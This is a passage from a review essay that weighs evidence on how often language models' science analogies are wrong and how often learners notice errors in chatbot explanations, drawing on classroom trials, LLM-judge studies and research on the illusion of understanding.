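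These results seem to conflict with Donnelly and McDaniel's, probably because the analogies were different in kind. Bernardo's passages, which followed Donnelly and McDaniel's method, matched each part of the mind to a part of the city as they went along, while the geology passages mentioned several everyday objects in passing. Wiley, Griffin and colleagues give an example of what the textbooks leave out in *Effects of instructional analogies on illusions of understanding in Introductory Geoscience*. One textbook compares the spreading of a continental glacier to honey poured onto a plate. Their longer version explains that the honey is too weak to pile up into a column, so it flows outward in all directions and forms a wide, thin layer. LaDue and Rhoades report that analogies mapped this fully improve understanding.

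So a model whose analogies are only as good as those in textbooks hasn't achieved much. A model that routinely explains how its analogies correspond to the science could do better than textbooks, but only if the correspondences are right. Explaining a false correspondence in detail might make it more convincing than mentioning it in passing.

### Learning despite errors

Readers may still learn from a model that makes mistakes. The best evidence is *When LLMs Hallucinate*, a preregistered trial of math tutoring. The researchers recorded their plan before collecting data, then randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, who worked through 12 math problems covering three learning objectives. The first group received accurate feedback written by a language model. In the second group, half of the feedback contained errors, in the third all of it did, and the fourth group got no feedback. Learners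 answered the same two questions before and after each lesson, and their learning gain was the difference between the two scores.

The learners with all-accurate feedback and those with all-wrong feedback both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. Since everyone answered the repeated questions, practice on those questions can't explain the difference. The learners with all-wrong feedback were also more confused and took longer than those without feedback, and learners rated feedback as less accurate when it contained more errors. Hence the researchers' explanation that learners detected the mistakes and thought harder as a result. (The published summary contradicts itself on whether learners found the faulty feedback more or less useful.)

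If that explanation is right, it limits what we can conclude about analogies from the trial. Learners can benefit from working out why something is wrong only if they suspect that it is wrong. They can often check mathematics by redoing the calculation, but they can't check the claim that enzymes are like conductors that way. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites 2023 research by Li and others, according to which feedback that calls a wrong answer correct is particularly damaging because students find the error harder to detect. A flawed analogy that fits what the student already believes could be damaging for the same reason.

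The group with errors in half of its feedback may be more relevant than the group with errors in all of it, because real explanations usually mix right and wrong. The summary reports significant gains for the all-accurate and all-wrong groups, but none for the half-wrong group. Perhaps learners who see one obvious mistake after another stop trusting the feedback and rely on themselves, while those who get a mixture have to judge each message separately, but the trial did not test this. Its lessons were short, and the researchers call for studies of long-term effects and of different types of error.

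### Where the two views part

Both sides can accept that analogies help people reason about unfamiliar things and that every analogy fails somewhere. They disagree largely about facts, including how often models' analogies are wrong and whether that is more or less often than the analogies people would otherwise read. If readers catch most of the flaws, as the learners whose feedback was all wrong apparently did, a bad analogy may cause only some confusion and lost time. If they miss most of them, the help they need depends on whether they lack the knowledge to see an error or have it but don't stop to use it.

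The critics' case also depends on whether the false beliefs survive later teaching and affect what people do, especially in medicine. Supporters need to show that the benefits don't depend on a teacher who knows where the analogy fails. If a short warning or a teacher's edit could prevent most of the false beliefs while still helping readers draw inferences as well as before, the two sides would disagree much less.

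## How often language models' analogies are wrong

Only one study seems to have directly counted the errors in a model's science analogies, and the model it tested is now several generations old. In *Unlocking Scientific Concepts*, Shao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) chose ten physics and biology concepts from Chinese high school textbooks and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write three analogies for each. Three of the researchers then checked the analogies and found errors in 14 of the 30 (47%).

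They sorted the errors into four types. In an "analogy object paradox", the familiar half of the comparison is wrong. The beehive with gates would be an example. An "inappropriate analogy" misrepresents the science, such as the claim that a cable's plastic coating holds the electricity in. In "object confusion", one object plays several roles, such as a pump that represents the battery in one sentence and a resistor in the next. A "logical contradiction" is a sentence or paragraph that contradicts itself.

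| | First prompt (30 analogies) | Four more rules in the prompt (30) | The model's own picks (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy object paradox | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| Inappropriate analogy | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Object confusion | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Logical contradiction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| No error | 16 | 16 | 6 |

Some analogies had more than one error, which is why the columns add up to more than the number of analogies.

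The share of GPT-4o's analogies that would mislead a reader could be higher or lower than the 47% with errors. It could be lower because only the inappropriate analogies, 23% of the first batch, are wrong about the science by definition. A false claim about beehives, for example, may not mislead a reader about biology. It could be higher because an analogy without errors can still mislead. An analogy for the immune response that the researchers classed as correct left out the cells that recognize antigens (the molecules that trigger the response), and some students in the classroom test then attributed that role to the wrong cells.

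Shao and colleagues tried two fixes. First they added four rules to GPT-4o's prompt, telling it not to force similarities that don't exist, to keep its objects consistent with science and common sense, to give each object one role, and not to contradict itself. Accuracy stayed at 53%. Object confusion became slightly rarer and object paradoxes slightly more common, but changes this small could easily be due to chance.

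Then they had GPT-4o pick the best of its three candidates for each concept, and reported an accuracy of 60% for the ten it picked. But they classed only three of the ten as incorrect, which would make the accuracy 70%. The published figure fits only if they also counted as a failure one explanation that was accurate but wasn't an analogy. (Elsewhere in the study they rejected "driving speed" for the same reason, because a car's speed is an example of speed rather than a comparison for it.) Picking at random from analogies that are 53% correct would give five or six good ones out of ten, so the result is little evidence that GPT-4o could recognize its own mistakes.

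All five of the biology picks were sound. In physics, three of the five were incorrect, one was the non-analogy, and one was correct but asked students to imagine something that doesn't exist. A physics teacher at the school blamed the attempt to find a match for every feature of a concept. A nuclear chain reaction is like a row of falling dominoes, for example. But the conversion of mass into energy is too abstract to have an everyday counterpart, so a model that has to supply one will probably supply a false one.

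Thirty analogies are too few to give a precise rate. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 70% even if the analogies were independent, and they weren't, because there were three for each concept.

The rate is also out of date. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on questions about quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics, compared with 85.3% for the older Opus 4.6. A model that answers physics questions more accurately should make fewer false claims about physics, but it may still struggle to find a good analogy for something with no everyday equivalent. No one appears to have published an error count for science analogies by any model released in 2026.

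### Scoring analogies automatically

One reason for the lack of newer counts may be that experts have to read every analogy. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the scoring. *Teaching Through Analogies* (Barakat and Kochmar, 2026) splits analogy-making into stages and tests 12 models from 2024 and 2025 on them, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-4-Fast. For most of the scoring, it compares the models' output with SCAR, a collection of 400 analogies in which people marked the parts that correspond.

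In the first stage, each model suggested 20 sources, or familiar things to compare a concept to, and succeeded if at least one was close in meaning to the source in SCAR. The best models succeeded for about 75% of concepts. The other 25% aren't necessarily errors, because good comparisons that SCAR's writers hadn't thought of didn't count.

In the second stage, the models had to match the parts of each analogy's two halves. In one version, they received both sets of parts in shuffled order, such as nucleus, electrons and energy levels for the atom, and planets, orbital distance and sun for the solar system. Grok-4-Fast matched every pair correctly for 78% of the analogies. In earlier research, GPT-4 had scored 62% and people 86%. In a harder version, the models had to name the parts of the source themselves, and even for the best models, only 47% of the parts came close to those in SCAR.

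In the third stage, the models wrote out the explanation, and software measured how similar it was in meaning to the human one. When the models also received lists of the parts, the similarity rose from about 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is identical. But this kind of measure is poor at detecting errors. "A wire twice as thick carries four times the current" would probably score almost the same with "sixteen" in place of "four".

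None of these scores is an error rate. Barakat and Kochmar also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rate pairings such as "cell" and "factory" from 1 to 3 on whether they made intuitive sense, whether their parts could correspond, and whether they would help a learner. The models' first suggestions averaged 2.46 for sense, 1.84 for correspondence and 1.90 for helpfulness. The models were thus better at finding comparisons that make intuitive sense than ones whose parts correspond, which is what critics of misleading analogies worry about. However, a 2 for correspondence can simply mean that the comparison covers only part of the concept.

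Nobody can check every chatbot analogy by hand, so it matters how far such a judge can be trusted. Seven graduate students rated 45 of the pairings on the same scales. The average correlation between Claude's ratings and theirs was 0.51 for helpfulness, 0.37 for sense and 0.34 for correspondence, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Claude therefore agreed with the students least on correspondence, the scale closest to whether an analogy is wrong. This may not be because Claude rated badly, since the students also agreed least with each other on correspondence, and they were studying AI and business, while the concepts included platelets and isotope dating.

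Claude agreed more closely with the students' rankings of three candidate sources for the same concept, with a correlation of at least 0.46 for five of the seven students. Barakat and Kochmar conclude that a model is better at comparing analogies than at giving them absolute scores. A company could therefore use a model to choose among several drafts, but the best draft can still be wrong, as GPT-4o's physics picks were.

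People can agree well on errors if they know what to look for. Agreement among Shao and colleagues' three annotators was at least 0.83 for every type of error, where 1 is perfect, though only after they had discussed the types at length. A judge that looks for specific errors might therefore do better than one that gives general marks.

The sample ratings in Claude's instructions are also a problem, because a judge that uses them as its standard is likely to overlook the best-known flaws. The first of the ten samples gives full marks to water in pipes as an analogy for an electric circuit, on the grounds that learners can use it to reason about Ohm's law "qualitatively". That is fair, but the sample leaves out that width affects the two flows differently. Another sample gives the solar system top marks for its correspondence to the atom. Barakat and Kochmar's own diagram of that analogy matches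 energy levels to orbital distances, although a planet could orbit at any distance, while an electron in an atom can have only certain energies.

Lenient scoring can also make a model look much better. In *ANVIL*, Noviello, Birillo and Migut (2026) had GPT-4o write analogies for computing concepts. Eleven university teachers and doctoral students rated nine of them and mostly found the correspondences strong. GPT-5.2 then judged a set of 50 and passed 92% on the same criterion. Shao and colleagues found only 53% for GPT-4o, but they tested a different subject, and *ANVIL*'s prompt told GPT-4o to find a match for every property in the concept's definition.

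The two studies also defined success differently. In Noviello and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 rated each correspondence from 1 (misleading) to 4 (robust), and an analogy passed if its average rounded to 3 or more. An analogy with four robust correspondences and two misleading ones averages 3 and passes, though Shao and colleagues would presumably have counted it as wrong. Noviello and colleagues also had few bad analogies to test the judge on. The teachers had rated nearly all of the real ones as adequate, so the researchers added three deliberately wrong ones.

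### Analogies by students and by AI

The number of flawed analogies readers meet depends on how often models use analogies. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) compared students with AI in a spring 2024 university course for future engineers. The topic was the Morse potential curve, which shows how the energy of two atoms in a molecule depends on the distance between them. The energy is lowest at the distance where the atoms settle, rises steeply if they get closer, and rises and then levels off if they move apart.

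The students explained the curve as they would to a second grader, then had an AI do the same. Of the 839 students who answered everything, 323 (38%) used an analogy, compared with 806 (96%) of the AI explanations. The students could make analogies, since 805 of them did when asked to explain the curve through one of their own interests, but the AI did so without being asked. If that is typical, anyone who asks a chatbot for a simple explanation will almost always get an analogy, and even a low error rate would affect many people.

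Sirnoorkar and colleagues counted how often analogies appeared, but not how often they were right. Their preliminary impression was that the AI's analogies were "relatively conceptually correct", unlike the physics analogies in Shao and colleagues' study. Their printed examples include flawed analogies from both sides. One AI explanation compares the pull between separating atoms to that of a stretched rubber band, but a rubber band pulls harder the further it stretches, while the pull between atoms eventually fades.

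One student avoided this problem by comparing the atoms to friends, who annoy each other if they are always together and miss each other when separated, but drift apart after years without contact. Another compared the curve to the plot of a story and put the highest energy at the climax, in the middle, where the curve is lowest.

Explanations without analogies can be wrong too. In one such AI response, the energy is at its minimum when the atoms are at their settling distance, but in the next sentence it reaches a maximum there. To find out whether analogies make a model's explanations less accurate, researchers would also have to count errors in analogy-free explanations of the same concepts. Neither this study nor Shao and colleagues' included such a count.

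### Familiar analogies and familiar caveats

Some critics think models get analogies right only when people have already worked them out. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) imagine asking a model how the brain is like a computer. The model answers that both process information with electrical signals, but that the brain is massively parallel whereas computers are serial. Floridi and colleagues argue that the caveat, like the analogy, is something the model "has seen stated", so it doesn't show that the model checked the comparison.

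If they are right, a caveat doesn't show that the rest of the analogy is sound. Models would repeat common warnings and miss rarer ones, such as the warning that pipes and wires follow different laws. They would do worst on concepts that have no standard analogy. This could help explain why GPT-4o did better in biology. The biology teacher in Shao and colleagues' study mostly used comparisons with daily life, while the physics teacher mostly compared one physics concept with another, so a model may have seen fewer everyday analogies for physics. Repeating familiar analogies also has an advantage, since one that teachers have used for decades may be safer than a new one.

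The brain example illustrates the argument but doesn't test it, and much of the evidence behind the argument is old. Floridi and colleagues cite GPT-4's difficulties with SCAR in 2023, but newer models have since done better on it. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) similarly argues that models don't reliably match each part of one thing to a single part of another, but it also relies on tests of GPT-4 and other models from that period.

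One way to test the argument is to give models a puzzle whose answer they can't have seen. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 solved analogies between strings of letters as well as people did. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did much worse while people did about as well as before. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, repeated this kind of test on five recent models. Suppose the alphabet runs m, q, a, t, z. If "m q a" becomes "m q t", then "q a t" should become "q a z", because the last letter moves one step along this alphabet.

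OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of these problems, and 97% of a harder set in which the letters were two steps apart. It can't have done this by remembering the normal alphabet. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did worse, solving 59% of the first set and 30% of the harder one. People in an earlier study solved 51.5% of the harder set. Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet and warn against treating success as proof of general reasoning.

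Stories are closer to the analogies that readers meet. In *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026), models rated 20 short stories by how closely each paralleled another story. The correct matches illustrated the same proverb as that story, sometimes with quite different characters and settings, and some of the wrong answers resembled it only on the surface. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 0.82 out of 1, and two small Llama models scored 0.35. The better models use more than surface resemblance, although a proverb is itself a familiar pattern.

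Physics gives the critics more support. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, described imaginary worlds with different laws of nature to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models had to infer the rules, state them precisely, and predict what would happen in new situations. They passed 6 of 15 runs in a world where force equals mass times velocity (not acceleration), and none in "Decay World", which changed the laws in four areas of physics.

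In Decay World, the models almost never got the direction of a change wrong, but they often got the amount wrong because they slipped back into real-world physics. Similarly, strong models' remaining errors in the quantum field theory test included giving a familiar textbook result when the question called for a different one. Like many of the Decay World answers, the pipe analogy gets the direction right and the amount wrong.

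Zhang also had the models review their own work. In at least two-thirds of the runs that contained an error, the model reported no errors. These runs were long derivations in strange worlds, and a model may well do better when it checks a short analogy about real science. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a model's assurance that its analogy holds.

The best models of 2026 can therefore do more than repeat analogies, but they can still apply a familiar rule where it doesn't hold. These experiments didn't ask models to explain real science to a beginner. A more direct test would ask them to explain recent discoveries that have no standard analogy yet, and have specialists check both their analogies and their caveats.

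## Whether readers notice the errors

The closest anyone has come to testing directly whether readers notice the errors was a half-hour exercise at a Chinese high school. Shao and colleagues, who found errors in 47% of GPT-4o's first batch of analogies, gave four of the model's analogies to 49 pupils aged 15 to 17. The pupils had just started high school physics and biology and had not yet studied the four concepts: nuclear fission and fusion, wave-particle duality, blood sugar regulation and the immune response.

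The researchers randomly divided the pupils into two groups. One group received the textbook's explanations, and the other received the same explanations with a GPT-4o analogy before each. Pupils kept these pages beside them while they answered 20 multiple-choice questions, five on each concept, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The researchers excluded five pupils who left more than five questions blank, so each group had 22.

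### The watermelon analogy

Shao and colleagues had checked the four analogies themselves. They considered both biology analogies sound and the one for fission wrong. They thought the one for wave-particle duality was correct but fanciful, since pupils had to picture an amusement park ride that is both a slide and a trampoline.

The explanation compares fission to cutting a watermelon. The knife that splits the melon stands for neutrons, and the juice that splashes out stands for energy. Seeds then fly off and cut other watermelons, which is supposed to be the chain reaction. But the seeds also stand for neutrons, so two different objects represent the same particles, and seeds can't cut a watermelon.

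After the test, the researchers interviewed eight pupils, four from each group, for two minutes each. Some of the four who had read the analogies said the fission analogy was wrong and named a specific mistake, so at least some pupils can catch a flawed analogy without help. But the group with the analogies did no better than the other group on any of the five fission questions.

That doesn't mean the analogy did harm. Every pupil in both groups answered two of the five questions correctly, so those two could not have shown an effect. The groups tied on a third, and the analogy group had one fewer correct answer on each of the other two. The pupils may also have barely used the analogy, since all four said the physics explanations were short enough to understand without one.

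Even a pupil who believed the watermelon analogy might have learned mostly true things from it: a neutron splits a nucleus, energy is released, and further neutrons split other nuclei. Its most obvious error, like the beehive analogy's, is in the familiar half, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether pupils would notice a flaw like the one in the conductor analogy.

### Better scores and one omission

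The analogies seem to have helped a little overall, mainly in biology.

| | Textbook only | Textbook and analogies | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 56.8% correct | 62.3% correct | 0.052 |
| Biology | 40.0% correct | 47.7% correct | 0.042 |
| Physics | 73.6% correct | 76.8% correct | 0.408 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the analogies had no effect. The biology gain is less than one extra correct answer out of ten. In the interviews, pupils said the textbook's biology explanations were long and the analogies helped them get an overview and find the key terms.

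On one question, however, the pupils who had read the immune response analogy scored 27 percentage points lower than the others, a difference of six pupils. The analogy compares the immune system to a city's police and emergency services but leaves out the cells that recognize antigens, and the question exposed this omission. Some of the pupils who had read the analogy apparently attributed the missing cells' role to plasma cells, which release antibodies.

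The textbook page in front of the pupils named the right cells. Two of the four interviewed pupils said they read the analogy first, answered the questions, and didn't return to the textbook if the answer seemed clear. Pupils who work this way can't notice an omission, because nothing they read is false.

But the 27-point drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.116). The analogy group was 32 points ahead on each of two other questions about the immune response, and these differences were closer to statistical significance (p = 0.067 for each). Over all five questions, the group was about 8 points ahead. If these differences are real, the analogy misled some pupils on one point but taught them more on others, which is the trade-off that supporters of imperfect analogies defend.

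Pupils given the analogies were also more confident, with an average rating of 3.22 out of 5, compared with 2.71 for the others. Their confidence was higher in both subjects, most clearly for wave-particle duality, where the slide-and-trampoline analogy brought no significant gain in scores. Shao and colleagues call this overconfidence. They also found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy. For each concept, the rank correlation between the two was at most 0.2, where 1 would mean that the most confident pupils were always the most accurate. The relationship was just as weak among pupils who read only the textbook, so the analogies can't be the cause.

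The study can't show how often readers notice wrong analogies. It included only one, and the researchers interviewed only four of the pupils who had read it. They asked how the analogies had helped, not whether anything was wrong, so a pupil who noticed the error might not have mentioned it.

The statistics are also fragile. The researchers compared the groups' accuracy and confidence on the whole test, each subject, each concept and each question, about 50 comparisons in all, and did not correct for making so many. Even if analogies had no effect, two or three of these comparisons would probably look significant, and the biology gain (p = 0.042) could be one of them. The researchers conclude that analogies from language models are not yet suitable for pupils studying without supervision. That may be a sensible precaution, but their test doesn't show that pupils were worse off with the analogies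 than without them.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

The best measurement of how often learners notice a chatbot's mistakes comes from a study of false statements, not analogies. Li and colleagues built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors about the material. The 177 participants, including college students and older adults, worked through practice problems in a setting like an online course. They could consult the chatbot as much or as little as they liked, and also had an online textbook and a search engine.

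Every reply had a button under it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Participants still had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% for a group whose chatbot had no planted errors.

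People probably missed most of the errors they didn't report. Some may have spotted a mistake and not bothered to press the button. But if most had done that, they would presumably have ignored the false information, and their practice scores would not have been less than half those of the other group.

Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, which usually means that people were not assigned to groups purely at random. This weakens the comparison between the groups. The researchers used statistical methods to adjust for it, but the groups may still have differed in ways these methods missed. Even so, a gap of at least 30 points is too large to dismiss for that reason.

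People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors, while people who trusted the chatbot less reported more. According to Stevens News, however, scores suffered most among women and people who knew little about statistics beforehand. Learners who are less likely to report errors are therefore not necessarily the ones who lose most from them. Someone who misses a mistake may still solve the problem if they already know the rule.

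These learners were much worse at catching errors than learners in the math tutoring trial, *When LLMs Hallucinate*, appear to have been when all their feedback was wrong. One likely reason is that learners soon notice a chatbot is unreliable if it is always wrong, and the statistics chatbot was wrong only some of the time. A model that explains science well but occasionally uses a bad analogy is more like the statistics chatbot.

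### Judging an answer on request

People can do far better at spotting errors when they know the subject and are asked whether an answer is right. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, gave 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics problems from standard tests of basic concepts. Each problem came with an answer and a short justification from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and two of the answers were wrong. Every student had taken, or was taking, a course in mechanics or electricity and magnetism. They judged each answer without using AI.

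Of the 38 students, 36 rejected the wrong answer about mechanics and 34 rejected the wrong answer about electricity and magnetism. They were worse at recognizing the two correct answers, with 4 students rejecting one and 12 rejecting the other. In total, the students accepted 6 wrong answers and rejected 16 correct ones, which suggests that they were, if anything, too suspicious. Deutsch and Oca nevertheless conclude that engineering students don't reliably detect wrong solutions.

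Students who used AI more frequently were worse at judging whether answers were right (a correlation of −0.36). So were those who were more confident that they could spot hallucinations, though that result was not quite statistically significant. Deutsch and Oca take both findings to mean that these students were worse at detecting hallucinations. But the scores counted correct judgments on all four problems, and most of the mistakes were rejections of right answers, so the heavy users may have rejected more good answers rather than accepted more bad ones. It is hard to tell with only four problems and 38 volunteers from one university.

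These students needed to know some physics to succeed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that their participants mostly could not solve. They recruited high school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's most selective engineering colleges. Each problem came with an answer from the model DeepSeek-R1, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned an extra 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

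There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw something different along with the answers.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |

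In every group, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers. Overall, 54 to 60% of their judgments were correct, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Palod and colleagues report that explanations increased false trust, but their results don't clearly support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, in the group that saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other groups. An argument in favor of the answer made people accept slightly more wrong answers, but also many more right ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the 11-point difference between the best and worst groups could be due to chance.

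The effect of knowledge is clearer. Before each answer appeared, participants said whether they knew the solution, might be able to work it out, or could not solve the problem. In the group that saw no explanations, 80% of judgments were correct when people said they knew the solution and 47% when they said they could not solve the problem.

Finding an explanation helpful was a poor sign that the answer was right. When people found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they did not find it helpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. People use analogies to make explanations easier to follow, so these results suggest that many readers would miss the error in a clear but misleading analogy.

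Knowing that models make mistakes isn't enough for readers to notice them. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, a survey in Saudi Arabia, found that 75% of the students knew that models may give incorrect information, 72% said they would not trust it blindly, and 82% used models to simplify complex concepts. These answers suggest that the students mean to be careful, but they don't show whether the students can tell which explanations are wrong. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study had a financial reason to be careful with every answer but still accepted about half of the wrong ones.

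### Answers that contradict themselves

Beginners should find some errors easier to catch because they conflict with something else in the same answer. For example, the watermelon analogy gives two conflicting versions of a neutron.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on whether people use such clues. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people went along with it 9 of those times. But some people who noticed contradictions asked further questions. One of them, who saw ChatGPT give two different years for Tesla's first car, reached the right answer this way.

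In the main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions. They saw answers from a fictional chatbot, half of which were wrong. Kim and colleagues took the questions from facts in children's trivia books and kept only those that fewer than half of a test group had answered correctly. Some of the chatbot's answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers had generated the text in advance with real AI systems.

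Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one, more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. When the explanation contradicted itself, 69.7% of people still gave the chatbot's wrong answer, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. If the two sets of questions were otherwise similar, the contradictions changed the answers of about one person in seven.

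Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in explanations for only three questions. Those questions may have been easier than the others. Some people may also have seen a contradiction but kept the chatbot's answer because they didn't know which half was wrong. Still, these were good conditions for noticing contradictions. The explanations were no longer than 180 words and needed no specialist knowledge, and the researchers expected most people to be able to see the contradictions. They warn that people may miss contradictions in longer or more technical text, which would include many explanations of science.

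When the chatbot gave no explanation, links to sources reduced how often people gave its wrong answer from 78% to 68%. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. A reader who did open one could check a number such as Brazil's population. Checking an analogy this way is harder, because a page about enzymes is unlikely to discuss whether they resemble conductors.

### Which of these readers is most like someone reading an analogy

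The four studies of chatbot errors report very different detection rates. The last column of the table shows how much those rates reflect readers' ability to tell errors from correct content.

| Study | Task | Errors reported or wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learning statistics, with a report button | About 15% | – |
| Kim and colleagues | Answering trivia questions with a chatbot | 17–32% | 20–33% |
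| Palod and colleagues | Judging answers to hard exam problems | 42–53% | 25–40% |
| Deutsch and Oca | Judging answers about basic physics | 92% | 21% |

The people answering trivia questions rejected right answers about as often as wrong ones, so most of their rejections were probably guesses. This result was more likely because the questions were deliberately ones that people tend to get wrong. The participants judging exam answers did only slightly better than guessing. Only the engineering students, who knew the subject and had instructions to judge each answer, clearly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An older cited result falls in between, with people reading ChatGPT's answers to programming questions missing errors in nearly 40% of cases.

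Someone who asks a chatbot to explain enzymes usually doesn't know the subject and hasn't been told to look for a mistake, so they lack both of the engineering students' advantages. The statistics learners are the closest match, although they had a button and a bonus to remind them that the chatbot might be wrong. For a beginner reading alone, a detection rate near 15% is therefore a better first guess than one near 92%. But the 15% figure comes from factual errors, and readers may notice flawed analogies at a different rate.

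### Are flawed analogies harder to spot than false facts?

No published experiment appears to have tested how many flaws readers find in a mixture of sound and flawed AI analogies. Sirnoorkar and colleagues suggest that physics students could practice by critiquing AI analogies, but they did not measure how well students would do this. There are reasonable arguments both that readers would notice the flaws and that they would miss them.

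Flawed analogies are probably harder to spot, partly because the false claim is often not on the page. The statistics chatbot's errors were statements that a learner could look up in the textbook. An explanation that compares enzymes to a conductor can lead readers to infer that one enzyme is in charge without stating it, so they have no sentence to look up or report. If they search whether enzymes coordinate the body's reactions, they will find that some do, which seems to confirm the analogy.

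Readers also don't expect an analogy to match in every detail, so a pupil who notices something odd may assume the comparison is only approximate there. The same pupil would probably object to a plain statement that was equally wrong. An omission, such as the missing cells in the police analogy, gives readers nothing odd to notice.

However, an analogy gives beginners something they can check. A learner who reads that Spearman's coefficient works only for normally distributed data, which is false, can't test the claim without looking it up. But the same learner can spot the error in an analogy that has seeds cutting watermelons, because everyone knows they don't. Mistakes of this kind, in the familiar half of the analogy, were the most common type in Shao and colleagues' count of GPT-4o's errors. Readers can also follow an analogy until it predicts something they know to be false, as Chayes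 did when she reasoned from prisms to countless rainbows. They may also be more alert when reading an analogy, because they know that no comparison holds in every respect.

These advantages mostly help readers notice flaws in the familiar half of an analogy, and those flaws matter least. Everyday knowledge doesn't help them spot what is wrong with the conductor and police analogies. Readers can also test an analogy by its predictions only if they already know something about the subject, and few people know what a cell looks like when no enzyme is in charge.

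Analogies that contradict themselves fall between these extremes. A careful beginner could catch them, but the trivia experiment suggests that many people would not act on the contradiction, even in a short and simple text. Length may matter too. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* that learners caught more errors of logic when the chatbot gave shorter answers.

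In a proper experiment, readers would therefore most likely catch well over 15% of the absurd analogies and perhaps less than 15% of the plausible but flawed ones. The overall rate would depend on the mix of the two. If newer models stop producing absurd analogies but still sometimes produce plausible but flawed ones, readers will see fewer flawed analogies and may miss a larger share of them.

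## Why readers miss the flaw

A reader can miss a flaw in an analogy because nothing prompts them to look for one, or because they look but don't know enough to find it. Psychologists have mostly studied the first problem. Their experiments suggest that a familiar comparison can make a new subject feel familiar, and that many readers judge their own understanding by signs that have little to do with it. People also tend to misremember their own inferences from an analogy as things they read.

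None of these experiments used text from a language model, and none planted a flaw to test who would miss it. Most of the memory experiments were not about science. Together, the experiments offer explanations for the low detection rates, but they can't show how much each explanation contributes.

### Borrowed familiarity

People think they understand everyday objects better than they do. In a study published in 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as toilets, sewing machines and cell phones. People rated their understanding considerably lower after writing an explanation of how each device works, and lower still after being asked a question about the mechanism. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for familiar devices and for those with visible parts, perhaps because people can easily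 picture such parts moving.

Griffin and colleagues, who tested the geology analogies described earlier, point out that analogies bring such objects into science lessons. People can watch a boat sink lower as a crew loads it, but they can't watch the Earth's crust sink over thousands of years as rock piles up on it. A reader's feeling of understanding the boat may carry over to the crust, whether or not they have learned anything about it.

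Griffin, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) tested for this carry-over in *Analogies in Geology Textbooks May Create Illusions of Understanding*. 76 students rated how familiar they were with the everyday things used in 28 textbook analogies, such as floating ice cubes or a sponge soaking up water. Then they read 28 sentences about geology, which included the analogies for half of the students. All the students rated, from 1 to 5, how familiar each geological concept was and how well they expected to understand a short text about it.

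| Average rating | Without analogies | With analogies |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity of the geological concept | 2.03 | 2.90 |
| Expected understanding | 2.62 | 3.24 |

Students rarely gave a rating of 4 or 5 unless the sentence included an analogy. Among students who saw the analogies, those who knew the everyday objects better also expected to understand more geology (a correlation of 0.53). Among students who didn't see them, the correlation was only 0.25 and not statistically significant. Familiarity with the objects would produce this pattern if it made the geology seem familiar too, but each group had fewer than 40 students, and the difference between the correlations could be due to chance.

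Some of the textbook comparisons could hardly have made anything feel familiar, because students didn't know the things being compared. For example, most students gave adding ballast to a submarine the lowest possible familiarity rating.

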